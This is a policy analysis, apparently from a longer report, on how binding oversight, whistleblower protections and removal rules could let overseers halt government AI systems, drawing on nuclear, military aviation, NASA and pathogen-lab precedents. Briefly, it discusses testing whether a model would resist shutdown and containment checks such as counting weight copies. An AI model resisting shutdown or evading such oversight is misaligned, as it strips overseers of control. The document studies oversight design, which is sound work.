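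In March 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shut down its Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Authorizes Browns Ferry 3 Restart* (1995) describes the shutdown as voluntary and attributes it to poor performance, equipment failures and managers who could not identify and correct problems. The commission therefore did not need to order a halt, and its influence came from controlling the restart. According to Dalton's *NRC Gives Go-Ahead For Browns Ferry-1 Restart* (2007), TVA kept its licenses but agreed to make repairs and get the commission's approval before restarting any of the three reactors.

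Unit 2 restarted in May 1991. The case study *Browns Ferry Unit 2* reports an outage of 6.7 years, starting in September 1984, and a cost of nearly $1.3 billion. Unit 3 restarted in November 1995. The commission did not authorize unit 1 to restart until May 2007, 22 years after the shutdown.

TVA did not spend most of that time waiting for the regulator. It left unit 1 idle for years and decided only in 2002 to refurbish it. The final approval for unit 3 took ten days. Commission staff recommended a restart at an open meeting on November 9, 1995, and on November 15 the chairman, Shirley Ann Jackson, authorized the regional administrator to allow it. NRC's *Browns Ferry Restart Unit 3* (1995) records that TVA received oral permission at 9:32 a.m. on November 19, after staff had briefed the administrator on the reactor's condition.

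The case doesn't show whether the commission could have kept the reactors closed against determined opposition, because TVA had shut the plant itself and promised to wait. The commission's power over the plant's license probably made that promise easier to get. The commission's position also depends on how freely a President can dismiss its members.

Reactor licenses expire, but only after long terms. In 2025, the commission renewed all three Browns Ferry licenses for another 20 years (Dalton, 2025, *US Regulator Extends All Three Browns Ferry Nuclear Reactor Licences*). An AI license of that length would outlast many generations of models.

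### Britain's military aviation regulator

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in midair, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, reported in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for decades. He also found that budget cuts and reorganizations had distracted the Ministry of Defence from keeping its aircraft airworthy.

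Haddon-Cave recommended an independent regulator, and the ministry set up the Military Aviation Authority in 2010. Since 2015 it has been part of the Defence Safety Authority, which also covers other military hazards. The aviation authority writes the rules for military flying, audits the services and approves the organizations that design and maintain their aircraft. It can restrict or withdraw these approvals. Its powers come from the Defence Secretary, so they work much like an order from the top of the ministry.

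Under a Military Aviation Authority regulation, the services name senior officers, known as duty holders, who are personally accountable for the risk to life from flying and must halt flying if that risk becomes intolerable. This fixes one of the problems behind Robodebt, which was that no named person had a duty to act. But duty holders work for the organisation that operates the aircraft, so they also want the aircraft to fly.

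In one halt under this system, the RAF paused Air Cadet gliding in April 2014 because of airworthiness concerns. Gliding resumed only gradually over the following years, and in 2016 the ministry announced large cuts to the glider fleet. The RAF appears to have made the decision itself, so the case is weak evidence of the regulator's power. Public cases of the authority grounding aircraft over a service's objections are hard to find. The authority may not need to do so often if commanders act first, or it may avoid such confrontations.

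The authority's main weakness is that both it and the services it regulates answer to the Defence Secretary, who could overrule it. Many of its staff are serving officers, who may later return to the service they inspected.

The Military Aviation Authority has started to consider AI. Its *MAA regulatory notices (RN)* (2025) lists a February 2024 notice on using AI in safety-critical systems aboard military aircraft. The authority also uses such notices to announce its yearly work program and ask for suggestions, so this one may not contain requirements that an inspector could enforce.

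### NASA's technical authority

The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on February 1, 2003, killing its seven astronauts, because foam had damaged its wing during launch. The investigation board found that cost and schedule had taken priority over safety. Warwick quotes board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

The board wanted NASA to take technical decisions away from the managers responsible for launching on time. It proposed an independent authority that would set the shuttle's technical standards and be the only body that could waive them. According to the recommendation, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, the authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly so program managers could not cut its budget.

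NASA first gave these powers to a group of selected engineers spread across the agency. After Michael Griffin became administrator in 2005, he and the chief engineer moved the authority into NASA's existing engineering departments. This kept decisions with people who knew the hardware and were outside the shuttle program's management. But their superiors were still responsible for NASA's work as a whole, and disputes could go up to the administrator.

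In one such dispute, in June 2006, the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off its fuel tank. Griffin overruled them. He thought the danger was mainly to the shuttle, since the crew could shelter in the International Space Station, and he did not want to delay the remaining flights. Scolese and O'Connor accepted the decision because the crew could shelter there. Discovery launched on July 4 and returned safely, although one safe flight cannot show that the risk was acceptable.

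The independent authority the board had recommended was advisory in this case, because the head of the operator made the final decision. NASA had also controlled the restart after Columbia. The shuttle flew again in July 2005, about two and a half years after the accident, but it lost more foam on that flight and then stayed on the ground for nearly another year.

### What the stronger regulators have in common

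| Regulator and operator | License or order | Separate chain of command | Own inspectors | Published standards | Control of restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC and the Army institute | Registration for up to three years; suspension orders | Yes, up to the President | Yes | Yes, with a severity scale | Yes; the Army could add conditions |
| NRC and TVA | Long-term license; orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, with TVA's agreement |
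| Military Aviation Authority and the British services | Approvals for organizations; orders within the ministry | Partly; both answer to the Defence Secretary | Yes | Yes | Over approvals it has withdrawn; otherwise mostly the duty holder |
| NASA's technical authority and the shuttle program | Control of technical waivers | Partly; both answer to the administrator | Engineers and safety staff within NASA | Yes | No; the administrator decides |

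The separate chain of command seems to matter most. Scolese and O'Connor had the expertise and standing to object, but their boss overruled them. The Army could not overrule CDC in that way. Published standards cannot explain the differences, since all four regulators have them.

A permit requirement also shifts the burden of proof to the operator, who has to satisfy the regulator before starting and before restarting. A laboratory without a valid registration cannot work with Ebola, even if nobody has shown that the laboratory is dangerous. An inspector general, by contrast, has to persuade the agency that something is wrong.

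Binding oversight has drawbacks. The Army lost months of research on treatments for deadly diseases, and TVA had to do without reactors that could have supplied electricity. The pathogen rules limit such losses somewhat by letting the health secretary exempt a laboratory that is needed to respond to a public health emergency. The secretary can extend that exemption only once, by 30 days, whereas the Homeland Security Department's AI waivers can last indefinitely.

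### What AI lacks

American agencies don't need an outside permit to train or use an AI model. No regulator can send inspectors into a government data center to order a training run to stop, or decide whether it may start again. Congress could create a permit requirement and these powers by law, but it would be harder to supply the standards for applying them.

During one inspection at Fort Detrick, staff released smoke near an open laboratory door and watched it drift into the corridor. Air in such a laboratory is supposed to flow inward, so anyone present could see the problem. No comparable test exists for whether an AI model would help someone make a weapon or resist being shut down. Testers can ask a model dangerous questions, but the results depend on how they ask and how long they keep trying. Two competent teams might disagree, and there is no agreed score at which a model fails.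 M-25-21 requires tests of high-impact AI but doesn't set such a score.

Binding oversight can begin before such tests exist. The pathogen rules mostly regulate the laboratory. An inspector can check the locks, the filters and the list of people with access without predicting what Ebola virus would do in a city. Similar checks are possible for AI. An inspector could count the copies of a model's weights and compare the number with the operator's records, check who has access to the weights, and watch staff carry out a practice shutdown. Such standards would suit a model in training at a national laboratory, where the main aim is to keep it contained, but would be much less useful for a system already in wide use, such as Maven.

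CDC can also suspend a laboratory to protect public health without showing that it broke a particular rule. An AI regulator could have the same general power from the start, but the power would be harder to use without agreed standards. The regulator would have to justify every halt from first principles to an operator that probably knew the model better and could claim that the danger was a matter of opinion.

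## Whistleblower channels for staff and contractors

When an overseer knows less about a model than the operator does, it depends on the people who test the model. Suppose again that a laboratory engineer's tests show that an AI model can give workable instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. She has a security clearance and works for the company that runs the laboratory for the Energy Department. The company sends the department a test report that omits this result, and training continues. She suspects that a manager hid the result.

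Some whistleblower rules require an official to look into a report. Others forbid retaliation for certain reports of danger or wrongdoing, which are called protected disclosures. Existing law gives the hypothetical engineer several protections against retaliation, but it requires hardly anyone to act on what she reports.

### What a federal employee could do

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers most federal civil servants. It does not cover contractors' employees, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Whistleblower Protection Act (WPA)* (2024). It also excludes the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies.

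A federal employee with the same evidence could take it to the Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency that receives disclosures and investigates retaliation. The Special Counsel has 45 days to decide whether the information probably shows wrongdoing or a serious danger. If so, the agency head must investigate and report back in writing, normally within 60 days, and the Special Counsel sends the report to the President and Congress. This means the agency head investigates his or her own agency, which doesn't have to stop using the AI system in the meantime.

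The Special Counsel can demand such an investigation only if the report comes from a current or former employee of the agency, an applicant for a job there, or another federal employee who learned of the problem at work. The engineer is none of these, but if she showed the missing result to the federal official who manages her project, that official could report it to the Special Counsel.

A 2012 amendment also protects federal employees who reveal efforts to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress research, analysis, or technical information". Hiding a test result fits that description almost exactly. The main law protecting contractors' employees has no such clause.

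### The contractor law

Contractors' employees rely mainly on section 4712 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts*. It protects reports of danger, of gross mismanagement of a federal contract and of legal violations related to one, but only if the employee tells one of these:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general
- the Government Accountability Office
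- a federal employee who oversees or manages the contract
- the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- someone at the company whose job includes investigating or addressing misconduct

Section 4712 does not list journalists among the people who can receive a protected disclosure. An engineer may naturally tell her team leader first, but the section may not protect her unless dealing with misconduct is part of the team leader's job.

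Section 4712 does not require any of these recipients to investigate the model. An inspector general who receives her report through a hotline could open an inquiry, and the federal contracting officer might be able to halt the training, but either can decline. The law's deadlines begin only when she complains of retaliation.

If the company demotes her, she has three years to complain to the Energy Department's inspector general, who normally has 180 days to investigate. The Energy Secretary then has 30 days to order a remedy, such as reinstatement with back pay, or refuse one. If the Secretary refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, she can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. She has to show that her report contributed to the demotion. The company can still win, but only with clear and convincing evidence that it would have demoted her without the report.

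The right to a jury is valuable because the Secretary's department runs the AI system and may not want to hear about the test. Federal employees usually have to take retaliation claims to an administrative board instead, so the contractor's engineer is better protected in this respect than a civil servant.

A contractor's employee is less well protected if the pressure to retaliate comes from the government. A company may not retaliate at a federal official's request, unless the official issues a directive that leaves the company no choice and has the authority to do so. A government operator with the power to order staff off a project could therefore have her removed, and the company would have a defense.

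The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Scope of subpart* excludes contractors for the Pentagon, NASA and the Coast Guard from the section 4712 procedures. A parallel law, the U.S. Code's *Contractor employees* section (10 U.S.C. 4701), covers those contractors' staff. An engineer who works on the Maven targeting system for Palantir would start with section 4701.

### The Energy Department's own rules

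The Energy Department has a separate regulation for its contractors' employees, 10 CFR 708. It protects reports to department officials, members of Congress and the employer, which would include the engineer's team leader. It can also protect a worker who refuses to take part in something she reasonably fears could seriously injure employees or the public, if she has first asked the employer to correct the problem. The engineer might therefore be able to refuse to work on the training run, but this would not stop it, since the company could give the work to somebody else.

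She would have only 90 days after the retaliation to complain under 10 CFR 708. The department's Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates and decides such cases, so the operator's own staff judge the dispute, though not the office that runs the laboratory. She generally cannot pursue the same complaint under two laws at once. If she told only her team leader, 10 CFR 708 is probably her better choice. If she went to Congress or an inspector general, section 4712 gives her more time to complain and lets her seek a jury trial.

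### Work for an intelligence agency

Section 4712 does not apply to the intelligence community, or to anything a contractor's employee discovers while working for part of it. The Energy Department's intelligence office belongs to that community. If that office had ordered the model, section 4712 would not protect the engineer, even if she did the same work.

Another law, the U.S. Code's *Prohibited personnel practices in the intelligence community* section, protects some intelligence contractors' staff. They may report to their own superiors, responsible agency officials, certain inspectors general, the Director of National Intelligence and the congressional intelligence committees. This shorter list excludes the Government Accountability Office, the courts and other members of Congress. The law is broader in what staff may report, since it covers ordinary as well as gross mismanagement.

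This law applies to contractors for six named agencies, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, and for any other unit the President has designated as mainly doing foreign intelligence work. The Energy Department's intelligence office is not one of the six. Unless a President has designated it, its contractors' employees may be covered by neither law and have to rely on the department's own rules.

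The intelligence agencies also have a procedure for getting an "urgent concern" to Congress. An employee or contractor reports a serious problem with an intelligence activity to the inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether the report is credible. If it is, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the person who reported it can still approach the committees, after telling the inspector general and getting instructions on how to contact them securely. Differences of opinion about public policy do not count as urgent concerns.

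This 21-day process is the fastest route to Congress in any of these laws, but an agency can break the deadline. In 2019 the inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine credible and urgent, but the acting Director of National Intelligence held it back. The committees received it only after weeks of public pressure.

### How an agency can use a security clearance to retaliate

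The engineer needs a security clearance to do her job, and the government decides whether she keeps it. An agency that wanted to remove her could suspend the clearance. Her employer could then dismiss her for lacking one, which would look like a routine personnel decision.

Whistleblowers who lose a security clearance can expect little help from the courts, which have mostly stayed out of clearance decisions since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). In that case, the Supreme Court ruled that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance. Congress later barred agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation for a protected disclosure, but anyone who suspects retaliation must first appeal within the agency. A panel of three inspectors general can then review the case and recommend a remedy, but the agency head makes the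 final decision.

Courts defer to agencies on security clearances because a judge who restored one by mistake could expose secrets. But this gives the head of an agency running an AI system the final say on whether the system's critics may keep working on it.

### Why an uncertain danger may not count

The laws for federal employees, civilian contractors and intelligence contractors all protect reports of "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". According to the Congressional Research Service, the likelihood and timing of the harm determine whether a danger is specific, and the severity of the harm determines whether it is substantial.

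A live cable behind a wall that workers are drilling is clearly a substantial and specific danger, because it could kill someone within minutes. The engineer's model is harder to judge. It might help to kill thousands of people, but only if somebody steals or misuses it, follows its instructions and succeeds. Nobody can say when that might happen or how likely it is. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that experts disagree widely about the risks of advanced AI, which could make such a danger hard to prove. An agency could also call the warning a disagreement about policy, which the Whistleblower Protection Act does not protect.

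The engineer needs a reasonable belief that the danger is substantial and specific, but she does not have to prove that it is real. Her belief is reasonable if a neutral observer who knew what she knew could reasonably reach the same conclusion.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes a proposal to change the test so that a disclosure would qualify if the employee reasonably believed that making it would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 1% chance that her model will contribute to a mass killing in the next five years, and that a warning could halve it. A court applying the present test might find the harm too unlikely and too far off, but under the proposed test it would ask only whether she had good grounds to think that her warning would lower the risk.

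The proposal suits AI better, but it may be too broad, because almost any complaint about a powerful model could lower some risk slightly. Congress would probably need to define "catastrophic" and ask for some evidence, such as a test result.

Under present law, the engineer has an easier argument if the company's contract requires it to report every test. Leaving one out could then be a legal violation or gross mismanagement, and she would not need to predict what the model might do. Protection is weakest for people who warn about a model when everyone has followed the rules. An agency could therefore give whistleblowers at its contractors stronger protection, without any new law, by writing contracts that require companies to report all their safety tests.

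### Recording dissent and resolving it

The manager may have seen the result, judged it harmless and left it out of the summary without meaning to hide it. The engineer would then have a technical disagreement with her manager, and a channel for accusations of wrongdoing would be a poor place to settle it.

Several agencies have dissent channels. Some only ensure that leaders see the objection, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that leaders then have little obligation to respond. Other channels must resolve the dispute. She recommends the second type for a government AI project and points to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's differing professional opinions process, in which a three-person panel reviews the objection. Ideally, the panel's members know the subject and work outside the objector's chain of command. The objector can appeal the outcome and can stay anonymous by having a surrogate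 speak for them.

Even when an agency must resolve a dispute, the dissenter can lose, and the disputed activity can continue while the panel works. In 2013 Michael Peck, the commission's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process to argue that the reactors should shut down until the owner showed that they could withstand newly discovered earthquake risks. The panel disagreed with him, and the commission's top staff official rejected his appeal in 2014. The reactors kept running throughout. Peck may have been wrong, but qualified people gave him a reasoned answer, which few of the other channels guarantee.

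The Energy Department has its own process for differing professional opinions on environmental, safety and health questions. Contractors' employees have been able to use it, though Fermilab's contract no longer includes it. It is unclear whether the process would cover a concern that an AI model contains information about pathogens.

Dissent channels may not protect the people who use them. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that fear of retaliation has often deterred employees from using these channels, and that the Office of Special Counsel has called the legal protection for doing so "untested". She suggests that Congress write the channels into the whistleblower laws.

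### Retaliation at Hanford

Two cases at the Hanford site in Washington State show how long these protections can take to work. In 2010 Walter Tamosaitis, an engineer for the subcontractor URS, raised technical problems with a plant meant to treat radioactive waste, including the risk that its tanks might not mix the waste well enough to prevent dangerous buildups. His managers removed him from the project and moved him to a basement office.

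Tamosaitis wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which investigated and told the Energy Secretary in 2011 that the project's culture discouraged people from raising safety concerns. In 2012, the department stopped construction on the part of the plant with the most serious technical problems. URS laid Tamosaitis off in 2013. URS denied retaliating against him but paid $4.1 million to settle his lawsuit in 2015, five years after he spoke up.

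URS also dismissed Donna Busche, the plant's nuclear safety manager, in 2014. When the department's inspector general investigated, the contractors withheld thousands of documents, citing legal privilege, and the inspector general could not reach a conclusion.

Tamosaitis's warning contributed to a halt, partly because an outside board with its own experts took it up. His lawsuit was about how he was treated, not about the tanks. An AI engineer would have no comparable board to write to unless the model affected the safety of a defense nuclear facility.

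### The Sandia and Kansas City allegations

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board also takes confidential reports from anyone. Its *Addressing Safety Allegations from Workers and the Public* describes a set of complaints from employees at the Pantex weapons plant about undisciplined work, poor training and excessive overtime. The Energy Department improved its training after the board wrote to it.

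A larger case began in April 2024, when someone reported to the board faulty quality checks on parts that keep nuclear weapons safe while workers handle them at Pantex. A plant in Kansas City makes many of these parts, and Sandia National Laboratories, which designs most of them, decides whether imperfect ones are good enough. The report also alleged that Sandia managers retaliated against people who raised concerns.

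The board opened a formal investigation within about two months, and its staff interviewed some 40 current and former employees. In October 2025 its last two members, Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee, sent the results to the Energy Secretary. The investigators found no immediate danger from any particular part but suggested 19 improvements, five of them marked as priorities. In one instance, staff had approved, without adequate technical justification, the use of more than 300 measuring gauges that might not have been accurate enough.

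Several people at Sandia told the investigators that managers had retaliated against them or that they feared retaliation. They described losing duties, getting poor reviews and being left out of important meetings. Such treatment is harder to prove in court than a dismissal. Few of those interviewed knew about the department's program for employee concerns, and some who did were reluctant to use it. The interviews covered too few people to show how common the problem was.

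Summers and Lee also pointed out that only a small group has the access and knowledge to notice a fault in a weapon part. The same would be true of a classified AI model. If four people saw the missing test result, a promise not to name the engineer would not keep her identity secret for long.

The department had until April 15, 2026 to respond to the investigation. DNFSB reported two weeks later that the department had missed the deadline and had not explained why.

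### Who enforces the protections in 2026

A federal official who helped the engineer would depend on two agencies that President Trump has largely restaffed. In 2025 he fired Hampton Dellinger, the head of one of them, the Office of Special Counsel. His first choice to replace Dellinger withdrew amid opposition in the Senate, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Nominates Baldis to Replace Fired US Special Counsel* (2026). The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Senate Confirms Charles Baldis as Special Counsel of OSC* (2026) announced on August 7 that the Senate had confirmed his second choice, Charles Baldis. Baldis had worked at the agency since April 2025. The agency's funding has stayed at about $31.6 million since fiscal 2024, according to the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification*, so inflation has reduced what it can do.

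The Merit Systems Protection Board hears federal employees' retaliation claims. FedManager's *Senate Confirms Key Positions at MSPB, OSC, FLRA, and Other Agencies* reports that the board has two Republican members and an empty third seat, after Trump fired a Democratic member, Cathy Harris, in 2025. It can still decide cases. An employee who reports on a program the President favors might reasonably worry that either agency will treat them unfairly, though none of this proves that it will.

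Some officials can no longer use these agencies. In June 2026 Trump moved about 8,000 jobs into Schedule Policy/Career, a new civil service category for policy posts, which makes their holders much easier to dismiss. Agencies had one week to reclassify the jobs, according to *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026). *Trump strips civil-service protections from thousands of feds* (Wagner, 2026) reported that they include some at the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments. By August, agencies were advertising more jobs in the category, according to *Federal job listings provide clues for next set of Schedule P/C conversions* (Wagner, 2026).

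The engineer works for a contractor, so the new category does not apply to her, but it could apply to the federal official who receives her report and decides whether to pass it on. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* (2026) notes that the administration reads "policy" broadly enough to include people who work with unpublished proposals for rules or guidance.

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal employment rules, argues that Congress exempted policy posts from the usual protections in 1978. OPM also says that retaliation remains forbidden and that each agency will enforce the ban. Under OPM's *Policy Template*, which agencies may adapt, an employee has 15 business days to complain to the agency's own general counsel, whose office decides within 60 days. Nobody outside the agency reviews the decision. POGO, a group that campaigns against government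 waste and abuse, calls protection without independent enforcement "merely symbolic" in *Congress Can Shield Whistleblowers from Schedule Policy/Career*. The criticism seems fair for the cases that matter most here, because an official who accused an agency head of hiding a test result would have to seek protection from that agency head's lawyers.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report problems with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill with sponsors from both parties. It had not become law by July 2026 and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

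The bill would protect employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security flaw that could let someone steal an advanced model, or a failure to respond properly to a danger from AI. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the Attorney General or Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Secretary, and could go to court if the Secretary had not decided within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

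The bill probably would not cover government staff. It defines an employer as any "person" engaged in commerce who pays for work and does not mention federal agencies. Courts normally presume that "person" in a federal law does not include the government unless Congress indicates otherwise. The engineer would have a better claim because her employer is a company. Unlike section 4712, the bill would clearly protect her for telling her team leader.

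The bill would give her warning about the model less protection. It keeps the phrase "substantial and specific danger", adds dangers to national security, and also requires a failure to "appropriately respond" to the danger. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but object that a whistleblower might have to show both that a danger existed and that the employer handled it badly. An employer could cite almost any response as a defense. They also note that the bill leaves out many outside evaluators, who test a developer's model while working for another organization.

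The table compares how people in different jobs would complain of retaliation.

| Person | Where the complaint goes | Time limits | Who decides in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most federal employees | Office of Special Counsel | Can go to the Merit Systems Protection Board after 120 days | The board, then federal courts |
| Employee in the new policy category | The agency's general counsel, under OPM's template | 15 business days to complain; 60 days to decide | The agency |
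| Civilian agency contractor's employee | The agency's inspector general | Three years to complain; can sue after 210 days | Agency head, or a jury |
| Energy Department contractor's employee, under 10 CFR 708 | The department | 90 days to complain | The department |
| AI company employee, under the proposed bill | Labor Secretary | Can sue after 180 days | Labor Secretary, or a jury |

### Leaks, false alarms and sabotage

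The government has good reason to fear that a warning about a dangerous model could reveal how to misuse it. Section 4712 gives the engineer no new right to disclose classified information, so she could show the test result only to people with the right clearance. Federal employees have more freedom and may even go to the press, but not with classified information or anything a statute specifically requires them to keep secret.

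According to the Congressional Research Service, the executive branch has long claimed the power to control what agency employees tell Congress, and courts have sometimes been reluctant to settle the matter. Even a careful report to a committee could therefore lead to a dispute over whether the employee was allowed to make it.

Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to protect disclosures to the public when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. That makes sense for many commercial systems, but it would be risky for a classified model that can explain how to make a pathogen, because publishing the evidence could help an attacker. Requiring an inspector general to answer AI warnings by a fixed deadline would reduce the temptation to leak without creating that risk.

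False alarms also take up investigators' time. The Sandia and Kansas City inquiry took about 18 months and found no immediately unsafe parts. But it found weaknesses that could have let a bad part through later, so an alarm can be wrong about the immediate danger and still be worth investigating. The objective test of reasonable belief also screens out some of the weakest complaints, at least from people who want legal protection.

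A hostile insider might also raise safety concerns to slow a project down. Hastings-Woodhouse, who proposes letting any member of technical staff pause a training run, suggests two ways to limit this risk. A senior official could have to approve any pause longer than an hour, or staff could only request a pause, which a safety team would have to review quickly. The risk is much smaller with a whistleblower report, which cannot stop anything unless someone with the authority to do so finds it convincing. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects disclosures whatever the employee's motive, which is sensible for AI too. An overseer needs to know that a test result is missing, even if the person who reported it wanted the project to fail.

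## Protecting the overseer: appointment, removal, money and quorum

A whistleblower's warning does little good if the President can dismiss the overseer who receives it. For 90 years, Congress protected overseers mainly through for-cause removal laws, which let the President dismiss an official only for stated faults, such as neglect of duty. In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down one such law, and its reasoning probably applies to most federal boards that can give binding orders. Congress would therefore have to protect an AI safety board by other means, or write the law so that dismissing the board does not help the operator.

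### The ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces competition and consumer protection law. It has five seats with seven-year terms, and no more than three members may belong to one party. The law allowed the President to remove a member only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

In March 2025 President Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse them of any of these faults, but told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. The judge relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same protection at the same commission.

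On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the President in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts began with the Constitution's first words about the presidency, which give "the executive Power" to one person. A President needs officials to help use that power, and Roberts reasoned that voters can hold the President responsible for those officials only if the President can dismiss them at will. He found support in the First Congress's debates of 1789 and in *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 case about a fired postmaster.

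In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had treated the FTC as partly legislative and partly judicial, and so outside this rule. Roberts rejected that description because the commission writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues on behalf of the United States, all of which he considered executive power. He overruled what was left of the precedent. Few lawyers were surprised, since Roberts had called it a "dried husk" when the Court heard the case in December, the ABA Journal reported.

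Justice Sonia Sotomayor, who wrote the dissent, pointed out that impeachment is the only way of removing officials that the Constitution expressly provides. Congress had been creating commissions with protected members since 1887, and more than a dozen Presidents had accepted the practice. She thought elected politicians should decide how far to shield an agency from the President. She also listed agencies that will probably lose their independence, including the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which decided when the Tennessee Valley Authority could restart its reactors.

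The ruling followed a series of dismissals. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) reports that Trump had dismissed dozens of protected officials in his second term, and that members of at least eight agencies had sued. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that he had fired Democratic members of agencies that deal with job discrimination and unsafe products.

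Roberts did not define the limits of executive power or decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialized courts, such as the Tax Court, from removal. He also did not address inferior officers, who work under a more senior official other than the President. In 1886 and 1988, the Court let Congress restrict the removal of certain inferior officers. Those rulings still stand, but Sotomayor noted that the government's lawyer had not denied that the logic of his argument extended to such officers.

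### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Trump had tried to fire Lisa Cook, one of its governors, in August 2025 over alleged false statements on mortgage documents. No earlier President had tried to fire a governor in the bank's 111-year history. By law, a President may remove a governor "for cause".

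In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while she fights her dismissal. Roberts wrote that the President had to give her an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so, and that a social media post telling her to resign did not meet these requirements. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true or serious enough to justify removing her.

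Roberts also upheld the protection itself. He thought the Federal Reserve continued a tradition of keeping monetary policy out of politics that began with the first national banks. The First Congress chartered a national bank in 1791 whose directors answered to private shareholders, partly because Alexander Hamilton feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin its credit. A second bank followed in 1816.

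Critics doubt Roberts's account of the history. Sunstein argues in *The Constitution Is Not a Suicide Pact* that the early banks had nothing like the modern Federal Reserve's functions, and a Brookings commentary calls the account superficial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in *Slaughter*, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings.

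The exception is unlikely to help an AI overseer. The Congressional Research Service suggests that the Court may look for founding-era precedents before it allows other exceptions, and AI safety has no obvious one. Congress could not easily get around this by giving the job to the Federal Reserve, because Roberts wrote in a footnote that he was not suggesting Congress could give the bank regulatory powers remote from monetary policy.

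A board can still be vulnerable when its members are protected from dismissal. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that Presidents have other ways to pressure the Federal Reserve, and that the Supreme Court did not settle whether a President can fire the heads of the Fed's regional banks, some of whom vote on interest rates.

### What the rulings mean for an AI safety board

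Suppose Congress created a five-member AI safety board in the executive branch and let it order a national laboratory to halt a training run. The board would write standards, inspect laboratories, decide whether they complied and issue binding orders. These powers look much like the FTC's, so the President could probably dismiss the members at will, even right after they ordered a halt.

Roberts distinguished the power to enforce the law in court from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which an earlier Court had described as help for Congress in its own work. A board that could only investigate and advise might therefore keep some protection from dismissal, but it could not stop an AI system. Congress apparently has to choose between giving a board that power and making its members hard to fire.

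Both halves of this trade-off can be disputed. Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a law "against private parties". A board that gave orders only to government departments would not obviously fit that description, and its lawyers could argue that it was helping Congress supervise the executive. That argument would be weaker at the national laboratories, because private contractors run most of them. To use it there, Congress would probably have to require the board to address its orders to the Energy Secretary.

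An earlier Supreme Court order counts against the argument. When Trump fired Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board, the Court let the dismissal take effect during her lawsuit. It said the board probably exercised "considerable executive power", even though the board's rulings on federal employees' complaints mostly bind the government. That was only a prediction at an early stage of the case. But a board that could overrule a cabinet secretary would interfere with a President's control of the executive branch at least as much as one that hears personnel disputes.

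The protection for advisers is uncertain too. Roberts also described investigation in *Slaughter* as "quintessentially executive", and Sotomayor's list of agencies at risk includes the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters. An AI board that could subpoena a laboratory's test results might therefore lose its protection even if it could not order a halt. The law firm Paul, Weiss expects more lawsuits over which agencies perform core executive functions.

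For military systems, even the dissenters might not have protected the board. Sotomayor wrote that under the old precedent the Court could still have stepped in if Congress stopped a President from doing his constitutional job in areas "like war or foreign affairs". A board that could switch off the Maven targeting system during a war would raise that problem.

Congress could try to use the gap the Court left for inferior officers. The Energy Secretary could appoint a laboratory safety chief who had stop authority and whom the Secretary could dismiss only for cause. But an inferior officer has a superior, here the head of the department that runs the laboratories. Protecting the safety chief's job would achieve little if the Secretary could overrule the halt, but if the Secretary could not, a court might decide that the safety chief was not an inferior officer.

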